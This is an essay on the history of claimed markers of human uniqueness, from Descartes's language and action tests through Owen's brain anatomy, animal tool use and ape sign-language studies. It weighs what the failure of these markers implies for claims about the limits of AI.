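# Failed markers of human uniqueness and what they imply about the limits of AI

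## Claims of human uniqueness and claims of limits on machines

Scholars have held since antiquity that some trait sets humans apart from the rest of nature. In the *Politics*, Aristotle attributed reason only to humans. From the third century to the nineteenth, European schools taught logic with a diagram that classed humans as the rational animals (Pothos and Widdows, *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, 2025). Later candidates included a structure in the brain, tool making, grammar and the ability to attribute beliefs to others. Many of these proposals failed. Other scholars claimed that machines could never do certain things, and many of those claims failed too. Some writers now conclude from this history that today's claims about the limits of artificial intelligence (AI) will probably fail as well.

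René Descartes claimed both that humans are unique and that machines are limited in a single passage in part five of his *Discourse on the Method* (1637). He argued that neither animals nor machines could use language to answer whatever is said to them, or act well in every kind of situation.

### Descartes's two tests

Descartes thought that nerves, muscles and blood move an animal's body much as weights and wheels move a clock. He held that nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but that two tests would expose a machine in human shape. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) follows the philosopher Gunderson in calling them the language test and the action test.

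Descartes granted that a machine could utter words, even fitting ones, such as asking what you want when touched in one place and complaining of pain when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that varied its words enough to answer the sense of anything people said to it, as the dullest human being can. The action test covers everything else a person does. Descartes thought a machine might match or beat people at a number of tasks but "would inevitably flounder ineffectually" at others, in Massey's translation, which appears in *Descartes's two tests for mind (and especially for animal mind)*.

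Descartes expected machines to flounder because of how he thought mechanisms work. He called reason a "universal instrument", meaning that a creature with reason can apply it to any situation, including one it has never met. A mechanism, he thought, needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action, so a machine that coped with all the events of life would need a vast number of them. He judged this "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes. Newman (2001), in *Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine*, points out that this is weaker than a claim of absolute impossibility, and that Descartes accepted that God could build machines far beyond anything humans could imagine.

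Descartes judged reason by breadth of ability, a point that *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also stresses. He did not accept skill at one task as proof of reason, since a clock keeps time better than any person. He even used animals' skill as evidence against their having reason, arguing that if they outdid us at some tasks by thinking, they would outdo us at everything, which they do not.

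Descartes was answering Michel de Montaigne, who had argued in the previous century that similar behavior implies similar faculties, so a fox that behaves cleverly has what makes humans clever. Descartes replied that the same behavior can have different causes. People who fall, for example, throw out their hands to protect their heads without thinking, and even against their will. A clever act may therefore come from reason or from mere mechanism, and an observer can find out which only by changing the circumstances and watching whether the creature adapts.

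Newman illustrates the method with a modern example, the wasp *Sphex*. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the threshold of her burrow, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. This routine looks less thoughtful when an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, because the wasp drags it back to the threshold and inspects the burrow again, as one wasp did forty times.

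Descartes was fairly exact about what would prove him wrong about animals. A single animal that used a sign to tell another something unconnected with any passion would have refuted him. In a 1646 letter to the Marquess of Newcastle, reprinted in *Descartes on the significance of language*, he set out what he meant by real use of signs. The signs need not be spoken, because deaf people invent their own. They must bear on the subject at hand, which excludes parrots but not the mad. They must also not express a passion such as fear, hope or joy, which excludes anything an animal learns for a reward. In his example, a magpie that says good day to its mistress because she always feeds it is only expressing its hope of eating.

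In a February 1649 letter to the philosopher Henry More (*Correspondence*), Descartes wrote that nobody had ever seen an animal use a sign to express a thought rather than a natural impulse. He admitted that he could not prove that animals have no thoughts, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts. His claim about animals therefore rested on the lack of any observed counterexample. An observation could refute it, but less easily than it seems, because a doubter can nearly always attribute an animal's sign to some such impulse.

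A machine that gives a sensible answer to whatever anyone says would refute the claim about machines. Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text and then usually trained to answer questions and carry out tasks, look very much like such a machine. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera write that these models appear to do what Descartes deemed "not conceivable". Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, adds that they draw reasonable conclusions across a wide range of subjects, from physical causes to the goals of other agents. If so, Descartes was wrong to require a separate arrangement for each action, since a single trained network answers questions that its builders never foresaw.

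The action test has held up better. Pothos and Widdows count a body among the main things chatbots still lack, and good conversation doesn't show that a machine could manage in a kitchen or on a building site. The philosopher Erion reads the test as one of common sense, meaning the ability to do what even the most simple-minded adult can do. A body still matters on that reading, because much of what such an adult does requires hands.

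Newman would object to the verdict on the language test, arguing that Descartes's tests work in one direction only. Failing exposes a machine, but passing proves nothing, because a good enough machine could imitate any behaviour. Most commentators think Descartes also meant passing to reveal reason. On Newman's account, Descartes denied that a machine could use words *in order to* declare its thoughts, and no transcript of a conversation can refute that. This reading fits his remarks about God's machines. It fits his letter to More less well, since he there called speech the only certain sign of thought in a body, which suggests that a speaker can pass the test. Whichever reading is right, a single output can refute a claim about what machines can produce, but not a claim about what lies behind the output.

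### Markers and ceilings

Descartes treated language as a *uniqueness marker*, a trait that its proponents say all normal humans have and every animal or machine lacks. A marker fails if a non-human has the trait or if some normal humans lack it. Descartes took care to guard against the second kind of failure, which is why he repeatedly mentions the dull, the mad and the deaf.

A *ceiling claim* concerns machines only. It holds that AI, or one kind of AI, cannot reach some ability, not just that it has not reached it yet. For example, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends what it calls an "impossibility claim" about machines matching human general intelligence.

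Three kinds of claim are easy to confuse. "No animal does X" is a generalisation from observation, and one reliable sighting refutes it. "No machine does X yet" describes machines at the time of writing, so it can be true then and out of date a year later. "No machine can do X" covers every future machine as well, so a list of present failures does not establish it. It needs an argument for why the failures will continue, such as the one Descartes gave.

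Rothschild quotes two dismissals of neural networks that show the difference. Carruthers wrote in 2002 that there were "principled reasons" why such networks cannot explain the structured thinking and one-shot learning of humans and other animals. Samuels wrote in 2010 that "at the time of writing" nobody had a remotely plausible account of human reasoning in terms of such networks. Rothschild's comment is that nobody can dismiss the approach in this way any longer. That is fair, but the two remarks have not aged alike. Samuels reported on the state of a field, and the report may well have been accurate in 2010. Carruthers set a ceiling, for one kind of AI. (Strictly, both wrote about explaining human thought. A network that reasons well need not reason as people do, so the success of language models bears on their remarks less directly than it would on a flat claim that networks cannot reason.)

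### Four ways a claim can end

Each claim, whether it sets a marker or a ceiling, has met one of four fates.

- Refuted: someone finds or builds a counterexample that meets the original terms. People held that only humans make tools, but chimpanzees make tools for catching termites and New Caledonian crows make hooked ones for catching insects.
- Redefined after a counterexample: defenders keep the word and change what it covers. "No machine can hold a conversation" becomes "no machine can hold a conversation with true understanding".
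- Narrowed to a weaker claim: defenders concede part of the ground and say so. "Only humans reason" becomes "only humans do science", once dogs have solved simple reasoning problems.
- Still standing: nobody has produced a counterexample. No animal has a language as complex as human language.

The animal examples come from Pothos and Widdows, whose view is that animals lack no essential ingredient of human intelligence, with complex language as the one obvious exception. A claim of human uniqueness can hold against animals but fail against machines. For example, Descartes's language test, at least as it is usually read, still separates humans from animals long after it stopped separating humans from machines.

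Redefining a marker after a counterexample causes the most disputes. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) likens it to the "No True Scotsman" fallacy, in which a speaker dismisses any Scotsman who contradicts a generalization as not a true Scotsman. A critic can likewise keep denying that machines have "true" understanding however well they perform. But new wording can be legitimate, because a counterexample sometimes prompts proponents to clarify what they meant all along. And if Newman is right about Descartes, Descartes's defenders do not need to redefine anything when a machine converses. The fairest check is to compare the new wording with what the proponents wrote before the counterexample appeared.

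### When a failed test means a missing ability

Deciding the fate of a claim also requires deciding which test results to believe. Psychologists separate *competence*, what a system is able to do under suitable conditions, from *performance*, what it does on a particular test. A system can do badly on a test despite having the competence, or do well without it. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) gives examples of both errors in animals and machines.

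Dogs once seemed to lack object permanence, the ability to keep track of things that are out of sight. In the standard test, an experimenter puts a reward in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the reward there and then shows the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly at this test. Later work traced the trouble to the container, which distracted the dogs so that they followed it instead of the reward, and several other tests now suggest that dogs do have object permanence. Something similar happened when language models struggled to add large numbers. Models receive text as *tokens*, chunks of characters that often occur together, so "100" may be a single token, and the numbers in a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 are split into pieces that do not line up digit by digit. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better.

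A famous example of the opposite error is Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues his owner gave him unknowingly. Voudouris and colleagues see the same problem in networks that recognised objects in photographs, sometimes more accurately than people. The networks' accuracy collapsed when researchers altered the images in ways no person would notice, which suggests that they had relied on superficial textures and patterns.

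Descartes anticipated the objection that animals fail to talk only because they lack the organs for it, in which case their silence would reflect a limit on performance and not on underlying ability. He answered that magpies and parrots can pronounce words but still do not converse, while people born deaf and mute converse by signs.

### The inference from past failures

A *base rate* is how often claims of a given kind have turned out false, and it serves as a starting estimate for a new claim of that kind. The past claims used to calculate it are the *reference class*. If historians find forty old claims of some kind and thirty of them proved false, those forty claims are the reference class and the base rate of failure is 75 percent. A person who knows nothing else about a forty-first claim would then give it a 25 percent chance of being true.

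*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a reference class of this sort, a database of 95 predictions about AI from before 2015 that Armstrong and Sotala analysed. Expert predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from those of non-experts, and a great many of them said AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. This record is a starting point for judging new forecasts of that kind. It would be little help with a ceiling claim, because it holds forecasts of when AI will arrive, not claims that it never can. Even with claims of the right type, the "impossibility claim" of 2026 could be grouped with every uniqueness marker since Descartes, with claims about machines only, or with claims that rest on a theoretical argument, and each class may yield a different rate.

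The inference from failed markers closely resembles the "pessimistic meta-induction" in the philosophy of science, which Pizzochero and Dellaferrera trace to a 1981 paper by Laudan. It holds that because scientists have abandoned many theories that were once successful, they will abandon today's successful theories as well. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* makes a similar point about AI. It warns that people who insist on a special human status risk falling back on a "god of the gaps", a phrase for a theology that finds God only in what science has not yet explained. Their list of qualities that AI cannot replicate would shrink with each advance.

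In its bare form the inference has two premises, and critics dispute both:

1. Most past claims that some ability belongs to humans alone, or lies beyond machines, have failed.
2. The ceiling claims that people now make about AI are claims of the same kind.

Therefore, most of the present ceiling claims will probably fail too.

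## Brain anatomy and tools, from 1857 onward

Descartes looked for the difference between humans and animals in behavior. In 1857 the British anatomist Richard Owen told the Linnean Society of London that the human brain has three structures found in no other animal. This could be checked by dissecting apes, and within five years several anatomists had done so and proved him wrong. Later scientists proposed other anatomical markers, most of which have failed or turned out to be differences of degree. Tool making, probably the best-known behavioral marker, has a similar history.

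### Owen's three features

In a Cambridge lecture of 1859, which repeated the argument of the 1857 paper, Owen divided mammals into four subclasses by their brains. The first contained marsupials and egg-laying mammals, and the second contained smooth-brained mammals such as rodents and bats. The third contained apes, monkeys and other mammals whose brains are mostly folded. The fourth, called Archencephala, or "ruling brain", contained only humans. This put humans and chimpanzees in different subclasses, just as it did horses and platypuses. Charles Darwin told a friend he could not accept separating humans from chimpanzees in this way.

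All three features lie at the back of the brain. The *posterior lobe* is the rear part of each cerebral hemisphere. In humans, it covers the cerebellum, a smaller structure underneath, and extends behind it. The *posterior horn* is the branch of each hemisphere's fluid-filled cavity that runs back into this lobe. The *hippocampus minor* is a ridge on the floor of the horn. Clark and Squire (2014) explain in *Similarity in Form and Function of the Hippocampus* that anatomists now call this ridge the calcar avis, or cock's spur. It is separate from the structure now called the hippocampus, which is important for memory.

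Owen knew how alike humans and apes are, which was why he needed a sharp mark to separate them. The geologist Charles Lyell, in *The Antiquity of Man* (1863), quotes Owen on the "all-pervading similitude of structure" between them, down to every tooth and bone. Owen wrote that "peculiar mental powers" went with the human form of brain, but neither he nor anyone else knew what the ridge did.

### The dissections

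Some of the evidence against Owen was already in print. In *On the Posterior Lobes of the Cerebrum of the Quadrumana* (1862), the surgeon William Henry Flower traced the error to the German anatomist Tiedemann, who wrote in 1821 that monkeys lack the ridge. Many textbooks followed him, but the French anatomist Serres had reported the ridge in baboons, macaques and a mandrill in 1826. Serres explained that others had missed it because the usual way of opening the cavity smoothed it out.

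The dispute became public in June 1860 at a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Oxford. Owen repeated his claim there, and the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley flatly contradicted him and promised to publish the evidence. In 1861 George Rolleston described all three features in an orangutan, John Marshall did the same for a chimpanzee, and Huxley dissected a spider monkey. Lyell counted fifteen primate genera that anatomists in England alone had examined in under five years. Nearly all the specimens came from the London zoo.

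Flower's paper was the most thorough. He took no side on evolution and saw no reason to think that this part of the brain mattered to the question. To compare species, he picked a landmark inside the brain and measured the length of the hemisphere behind it as a percentage of the length in front. Humans averaged 53. An orangutan measured 50, a vervet monkey 54, a baboon 57 and a common marmoset 62, so by this measure several monkeys had proportionally longer posterior lobes than people. Only the lemurs and their relatives were much lower, at 35 to 44.

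The ridge weakened Owen's case further. It forms where a deep groove on the brain's surface pushes the wall of the cavity inward. Flower found that the ridge, relative to the size of the lobe, was largest in several kinds of monkey, smaller in the great apes and smallest in humans. The French anatomist Gratiolet had already noted in 1857 that the posterior horn is proportionally enormous in monkeys, and that anyone who treated it as a sign of rank would have to place humans below them.

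Owen was a skilled anatomist, but he went wrong partly because he relied on a drawing of a chimpanzee's brain that two Dutch anatomists, Schroeder van der Kolk and Vrolik, had published in 1849. Marshall showed that a badly preserved brain can sag out of shape before it is drawn. The Dutch anatomists then dissected an orangutan, found all three features, and admitted that their drawing was wrong.

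### How Owen defended the claim

Owen never simply withdrew his claim, and he first defended it by arguing that the two sides meant different things by the same words. In an 1861 letter, *On the Cerebral Characters of Man and the Ape*, he allowed that his opponents had "spoken the truth, as they conceived it". But he defined the posterior lobe as the part that covers the back third of the cerebellum and extends beyond it, and he required the horn and ridge to match a textbook description of the human ones. He wrote that no known ape had any of the three by those definitions.

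Owen narrowed the terms again at the British Association's Cambridge meeting in 1862. According to a report of the meeting, he said in *On the Zoological Significance of the Brain and Limb Characters* that his claim concerned only the part of the brain behind the cerebellum, so any horn or ridge in the part above the cerebellum was irrelevant. He conceded that the brain extends behind the cerebellum in some baboons, and called this an exception that "serves to prove the rule".

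His 1859 lecture, written before the dissections, does say that human hemispheres reach further back than the cerebellum, so he did not invent that part of the definition afterwards. But the lecture also calls the horn and the ridge "equally peculiar" to humans, and no reader would have gathered that apes have both a little further forward. The new definition still failed, because Flower had examined a vervet monkey whose hemispheres extended an eighth of an inch past the cerebellum and had a horn and a ridge inside.

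By 1866 Owen had retreated to a difference of degree. In a long footnote to a new book he granted that apes have all the corresponding parts, but insisted that they have them only in a lower form, and he kept humans in their own subclass. The Spectator's reviewer that year could not understand how Owen still described the structures in apes as mere "beginnings and indications" after so many figures of them had been published. The reviewer also had a good explanation for why the original claim had caught on, which was that Owen had offered what amounted to a trade mark, a single named thing people could remember and repeat. The real differences, in size and proportion, are much harder to remember.

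Those real differences did survive. In 1874 Huxley, in *Notes on the Resemblances and Differences in the Structure and the Development*, of human and ape brains, listed them: human hemispheres are larger, both absolutely and relative to the body, and their folds are more numerous and less symmetrical. None of these gave a sharp boundary. The largest healthy human brain differed from the smallest by more than the smallest differed from the largest ape brain. (Both men also ranked human races by their brains, and Owen chose what he took to be the lowest race for his comparisons with apes.)

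At the 1862 meeting, Huxley said that the difference between humans and apes was psychical, not physical. The dissections refuted a claim about anatomy, but they could not show what apes could do, because nobody knew what the three structures contributed to thought.

### Cells, lobes and wiring

The closest modern parallel concerns von Economo neurons, large, very elongated nerve cells that the Viennese anatomist Constantin von Economo described in the 1920s. In humans they cluster in the anterior cingulate cortex and the fronto-insular cortex. *Von Economo neurons as a specialized neuron class* (2023) describes how their reputation grew. In 1999 Nimchinsky and colleagues reported the cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of humans and great apes but in none of 23 other primate species. The claim thus included great apes from the start, but Allman, Hakeem and colleagues counted more of the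 cells in humans than in apes, and some researchers suggested that the cells served social awareness and intuition.

Other researchers then found von Economo neurons in whales, and *Von Economo neurons in the elephant brain* (2009) added African and Indian elephants. These findings seemed to support a link between the cells and large brains and complicated social lives, which whales and elephants also have. But *The Organization of the Primate Insular Cortex*, a 2019 review, lists the cells in gibbons, macaques, cows, sheep, deer, horses, pigs and the rock hyrax, a furry animal about the size of a rabbit. It concludes that the cells are not restricted to animals with large brains or complex societies.

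*Von Economo neurons as a specialized neuron class* disputes much of this list. It argues that later researchers loosened the definition until it included any large spindle-shaped cell, a common type that von Economo had explicitly distinguished from his own. In genuine von Economo neurons, the cell body merges into its two main branches without a clear boundary, and the axon, the fiber that carries the cell's output, starts unusually far from the cell body. Few of the studies of other mammals checked for either feature.

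Owen had also argued that his opponents were misusing a term. The complaint is stronger here, because von Economo drew the distinction in 1925, decades before anyone reported the cells in a cow. But a strict definition does not restore the 1999 claim. The paper accepts that the cells found in the macaque's fronto-insular cortex in 2012 have the far-off axon, and it suggests that the type arose before the lineages of great apes and Old World monkeys split. In *An atlas of primate insular cortex reveals a signal-processing strategy*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted the cells of the macaque's anterior insula into 78 types and studied how its von Economo neurons process signals. Great apes and humans may still differ from monkeys in having far more of these cells.

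The old claim has persisted in places despite the evidence against it. *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems*, a 2013 review, said that among primates only humans and African great apes have the cells, although the 1999 study had also found them in orangutans. *Bias and Misrepresentation of Science Undermines Productive Discourse on Animal Welfare Policy* (2020) criticizes scientists who cited the cells as a sign of high intelligence in killer whales without mentioning that pigs and sheep also have them.

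Another candidate was the size of the frontal lobes, which many people regard as the seat of planning and self-control. In 2002 Katerina Semendeferi and colleagues found from brain scans that the frontal cortex takes up about the same share of the whole cortex in humans as in great apes, a little over a third. Defenders of the marker can point to smaller regions, such as area 10 at the very front, which *The Human Frontal Lobes and Frontal Network Systems* puts at 1.2 percent of brain volume in humans and 0.46 to 0.74 percent in other great apes. But area 13, also in the frontal lobe, is relatively small in humans. In 2018 Chad Donahue and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex, the forward part of the frontal lobe, takes up a share of human cortex about 1.2 times the chimpanzee's, which is a real difference but one of degree.

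Neuron counts made the human brain look even more ordinary. In 2009 Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues dissolved human brains into a uniform suspension, counted the cell nuclei in samples, and estimated that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected of a primate brain enlarged to human size. Primates pack neurons more tightly than rodents do, so a rodent brain with as many would weigh some 35 kilograms by Herculano-Houzel's estimate. Humans have more neurons than any other primate, but an African elephant has about three times as many as a human, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, by one count. That is nearly twice the human figure.

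The best current candidate for a uniquely human feature of the brain is its wiring. In *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025), Katherine Bryant, Rogier Mars and colleagues compared humans, chimpanzees and rhesus macaques. They identified bundles of nerve fibers that all three species share, described each patch of cortex by how strongly it connects to each bundle, and looked for human patches with no good match in the other species. Most of these were in the temporal and parietal lobes, at the side and upper back of the brain, in areas that other studies link to language and social thinking. The prefrontal cortex, by contrast, was distinctive mainly in ways that humans share with chimpanzees.

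Nobody has refuted this, and it fits the behavioral evidence better than Owen's ridge did, since language is the most obvious thing that humans have and chimpanzees lack. But the comparison covers only three species, and an area's link to language does not show that language needs that particular pattern of connections.

### Birds without a neocortex

Birds are the best reason to doubt that animals lacking a human brain structure also lack the ability that goes with it, an inference that every anatomical marker invites. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2026), in *Comparative transcriptomics reveals differences in cortical cell type organization*, describe the neocortex as a layered structure, found only in mammals, that supports perception, learning and decision-making. Birds therefore have no neocortex, but this does not show that they are poor at all three.

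Around 1900 the German anatomist Ludwig Edinger took most of a bird's forebrain to be an enlarged version of the striatum, a deep structure that he associated with instinct, and anatomists named its parts accordingly. In 2004 and 2005 an international group of neuroscientists replaced those names, arguing that most of the region corresponds to the pallium, the part of the embryonic brain from which the mammalian cortex also grows. In birds, the cells of the pallium mostly form clusters rather than the layers found in mammals.

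Bird behavior had been hard to reconcile with the old view for some time. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, had bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species also bend twigs, so Betty probably invented less than people first thought. Neuron counts helped explain such feats. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues found that parrots and songbirds pack neurons so densely that a large parrot or a crow can have as many in its forebrain as a monkey with a much bigger brain.

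The absence of a structure shows that an animal lacks an ability only if no other structure can do the same job, and scientists can seldom establish that. They can for sight, because seeing requires a response to light and an animal with no light-sensitive cells has no other way to produce one. Nobody has a comparable argument that planning or learning requires six layers of cortex.

Martin Stacho and colleagues reported in 2020 that fibers in the forebrains of pigeons and owls run in a grid much like the one in the mammalian cortex. A defender could therefore argue that birds have the important part after all, and that the ability may depend on a certain kind of circuit, with layers being just one way to build it. But the claim would then be about what a circuit does rather than about a visible structure, and we would have to test an animal's behavior to find out whether it has the ability.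 The same test is needed for machines, because a computer has no brain tissue and an argument from missing anatomy would deny it every ability, including the ones it plainly has.

### The tool-making animal

The idea that tools set humans apart is older than Owen's claim. In April 1778 James Boswell praised Benjamin Franklin's definition of man as "a tool-making animal" to Samuel Johnson, who replied that many men never made a tool, and that a man without arms could not make one. Johnson objected that the definition excludes some people long before anyone showed that other animals also make tools.

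In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Darwin rejected the common claim that no animal uses tools, citing a report from the 1840s that wild chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. The Duke of Argyll made the narrower claim that only humans shape an object for a purpose. Darwin agreed that this distinction was important but doubted that it marked an unbridgeable gulf between humans and animals. He favored the archaeologist John Lubbock's suggestion that early humans first used flints as they found them, splintered some by accident, and then began to use the sharp pieces.

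Kenneth Oakley, of the natural history museum in London, gave the claim its best-known modern form in *Man the Tool-Maker* (1949). Oakley knew that captive apes could make simple tools. In experiments that Wolfgang Köhler had begun on Tenerife before the First World War, a chimpanzee called Sultan fitted one stick into another to reach a banana he could see. But Oakley thought apes could improvise when a reward was in view, whereas humans shape objects for needs they only imagine.

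In the autumn of 1960 Jane Goodall, who was studying wild chimpanzees at Gombe in what is now Tanzania, watched a male she called David Greybeard push grass stems into a termite mound and eat the insects that clung to them. She also saw chimpanzees make tools by stripping the leaves from twigs. They sometimes carried stems from mound to mound, where the termites were out of sight. Later experiments addressed Oakley's point more directly. Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported in 2006 that bonobos and orangutans would take a suitable tool away and bring it back hours later, when they could use it.

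Goodall told her mentor, the paleoanthropologist Louis Leakey, what she had seen. In the popular version, he wired back, "Now we must redefine tool, redefine Man, or accept chimpanzees as humans." Goodall printed a longer, more careful version in *National Geographic* in 1963. In that version, Leakey lists the same three choices in a different order and says they face scientists "holding to this definition". The choices therefore applied only to people who had defined humans by tool making.

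Leakey's options leave out the simplest response, which is to drop toolmaking as a marker of human uniqueness without reclassifying chimpanzees as human. Most scientists did roughly that. The original claim that only humans make tools is false, and later versions of it are narrower.

Gibbons once failed a test for much the same reason as the dogs that followed the container instead of the reward. Early experimenters found that gibbons were bad at pulling in food with a string that lay on a flat surface, and concluded that they were less intelligent than other apes. But gibbons swing through trees, and their long, hooked fingers are bad at picking things up off a floor. In 1967 Benjamin Beck reported that when he raised the strings to about shoulder height, the gibbons took hold of them and soon got the food. Pulling a string is a borderline case of tool use, but in any experiment that involves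 handling objects, researchers can mistake a task that doesn't suit an animal's body for one that is beyond its intelligence.

Monkeys also produce sharp stone flakes, which once seemed a safer marker because archaeologists treat flakes with a typical set of scars as evidence of early human relatives. In 2016 Tomos Proffitt and colleagues described wild capuchin monkeys in Brazil that knock off such flakes by pounding stones together. The monkeys sometimes lick the broken stone, but nobody saw them cut anything with a flake. In 2023 Proffitt's team reported that long-tailed macaques in Thailand also produce flakes by accident when they miss the nuts they are trying to crack. Many of these resemble flakes from some of the earliest archaeological sites.

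This weakens the flake as a marker, but it doesn't show that monkeys make cutting tools. It also gives some support to Lubbock's old suggestion, because sharp flakes can pile up around an animal that has no use for them, and someone still had to notice that they cut.

Researchers are still reporting new cases of animal tool use. In 2025 Michael Weiss and colleagues reported that killer whales off the Pacific coast of North America break off lengths of kelp stalk and roll them between their own body and a companion's, apparently to groom each other. If so, the whales make tools without hands. In January 2026 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg described an Austrian cow, Veronika, who holds a broom in her mouth to scratch herself. She tends to use the bristles on her back and the smoother handle end on the softer skin of her underside. She did not make the broom, so her case is evidence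 only against the older claim that no animal uses tools.

### What remains distinctive about human technology

Nobody has seen a wild animal strike one stone with another to make a cutting edge and then use it, but this does not show that animals cannot learn to. In the 1990s the archaeologists Nicholas Toth and Kathy Schick taught Kanzi, a captive bonobo, to knock flakes off a stone and use them to cut a cord that held a box of food shut. His flakes were cruder than those of early humans, and he often preferred to make them by throwing the stone at a hard floor.

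People routinely use one tool to make another and join parts into a single tool, such as a spear with a stone point. Both are very rare in other animals, though Auguste von Bayern and colleagues reported in 2018 that captive New Caledonian crows fitted short rods together to make one long enough to reach food. Starting a fire is a clearer difference, because nobody has reported another animal that can do it. People in northern Australia do report that birds of prey pick up burning sticks and drop them elsewhere to flush out prey.

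The largest difference is how much people depend on tools. Some chimpanzee populations live without termite sticks. Humans cannot live in most of the places they inhabit without clothing, shelter, weapons or cooking, and no one could invent all of these alone. They inherit techniques that earlier people improved step by step, which researchers call cumulative culture. Tool making no longer separates humans from other animals, but no other animal has technology remotely like that of humans.

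## Syntax in apes, birds and language models, from 1957 onward

Grammar has lasted better than tool making as a mark of human uniqueness, partly because linguists have defined it more exactly. The American linguist Noam Chomsky began that work in *Syntactic Structures* (1957), where he asked what rules would generate all the sentences of a language and no others. In 1959 he reviewed a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who hoped to explain speech with the same stimuli, responses and rewards he had used to study rats. Chomsky argued that these could not account for human language. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes the review as a milestone in psychology's return to the study of the mind.

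Chomsky's case that grammar differs in kind from animal signals begins with the fact that people constantly produce and understand sentences they have never met before. In *The Faculty of Language*, Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch (2002) explain that the number of possible sentences is unlimited because anyone can make a sentence longer by putting "Mary thinks that" in front of it. Nobody can memorize an unlimited list, so speakers must have rules, and at least one rule must apply to its own results. This is *recursion*, placing a structure inside another of the same kind, such as a clause inside a clause.

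The rules must also group words. In "The cat the dog chased ran", the subject of "ran" is "cat", although "dog" is nearer. Rules about which word can follow another cannot capture this, because a speaker can put any number of words between "cat" and its verb.

Animal calls look very different from human language. Vervet monkeys, for example, give different alarm calls for different predators, but the calls are few, their form is fixed early in life, and they concern things that are present. Even with ten times as many calls, a vervet would still have only a list, not a rule that applies to its own output.

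### Apes that signed

By the 1970s several teams thought they had counterexamples to the claim that only humans have language. Earlier attempts to teach chimpanzees to speak had failed, possibly just because apes cannot articulate the sounds, so researchers turned to signs and symbols. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught signs from American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe. David Premack taught another, Sarah, to use plastic chips as words. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla, Koko, used more than 400 signs, and concluded that language was "no longer the exclusive domain of man".

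*Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (Terrace, Petitto and colleagues, 1979) contains the first full published record of an ape's sign combinations. The ape was Neam Chimpsky, or Nim, a male chimpanzee raised by people from the age of two weeks and taught to sign. He learned 125 signs before he turned four. Between the ages of 18 and 35 months, he produced more than 19,000 combinations of two or more signs, of which 5,235 were different.

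At first, Nim's sign combinations looked like grammar. He put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it only 124 times. When he combined a verb with a sign for himself, he put the verb first 788 times and second 158 times. The team checked whether separate habits could explain this, such as tending to start with some signs and end with others. If so, the frequency of any pair should follow from how often each kind of sign came first or second. The correlation between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.0036, practically zero. Nim also couldn't plausibly have memorized thousands of combinations.

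But Nim's combinations did not develop like a child's. Their average length stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 signs for the last 19 months of the project, while his vocabulary nearly tripled. Children who say "sit chair" go on to say "sit daddy chair", which adds information. Nim's most common two-sign combination was "play me", and his most common with three signs was "play me Nim". His longest combination, at 16 signs, began "give orange me give eat orange me eat orange".

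Videotapes then overturned the earlier result. The team transcribed three and a half hours of tape from nine sessions, this time including what the teachers signed. Of Nim's utterances that directly followed a teacher's, 39 percent merely repeated some or all of the teacher's signs, compared with 18 percent for children at a similar stage. The children's figure falls to 2 percent as they develop. Only 7 percent of Nim's utterances added to what the teacher had signed, against 21 percent for the children, and he mostly added all-purpose signs such as "me" and "eat". He also signed at the same time as his teacher in 71 percent of the utterances examined, usually because he had interrupted.

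The earlier statistics were correct, but the regular order of Nim's signs could have come from his teachers. The teachers and visiting experts in sign language had all missed this Clever Hans effect. Terrace later told Columbia Magazine that the team had been so busy with Nim that they "weren't paying attention to the teacher".

Poor teaching might explain Nim's results, since some sixty temporary volunteers taught him and many of his teachers were not fluent signers. Terrace and colleagues therefore studied films of other apes. In one of the Gardners' films, all 35 of Washoe's combinations followed a prompt or a similar utterance from her teacher. Her most famous phrase, "water bird" for a swan, was also weak evidence, because she had been asked what she saw and may have named the water and then the bird. The films were a small sample, but they presumably showed the apes at their best.

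Apes may understand more than they can sign. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that Kanzi, a bonobo, correctly carried out about 72 percent of 660 spoken requests, against 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. But a listener who knows the words can often guess what a request must mean. In 2017 the linguist Robert Truswell looked at the requests in which "and" joined two nouns, which a listener has to treat as a unit. Kanzi got only 22 percent of these right, usually ignoring one of the two things, while the girl got about two thirds.

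In 1979 Terrace's team granted that apes can learn many isolated symbols, but Terrace has since become more pessimistic. In *Why Chimpanzees Can’t Learn Language*, he says that Chomsky was right about chimpanzees but "for the wrong reason", because they cannot even learn words. He argues that chimpanzees use signs to demand rewards, much as Descartes said of his talking magpie, whereas infants also name things for the sake of naming them.

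### The recursion proposal

Meanwhile, other researchers were finding that animals share many traits that had seemed special to speech. People hear a smooth range of sounds between "b" and "p" as either one or the other, and scientists took this for a human adaptation to speech until they found similar boundaries in chinchillas, macaques and birds. Several other mammals also have a descended larynx, once a favorite explanation of why only humans talk. Hauser and colleagues concluded that scientists should presume continuity between humans and animals until comparative evidence shows otherwise.

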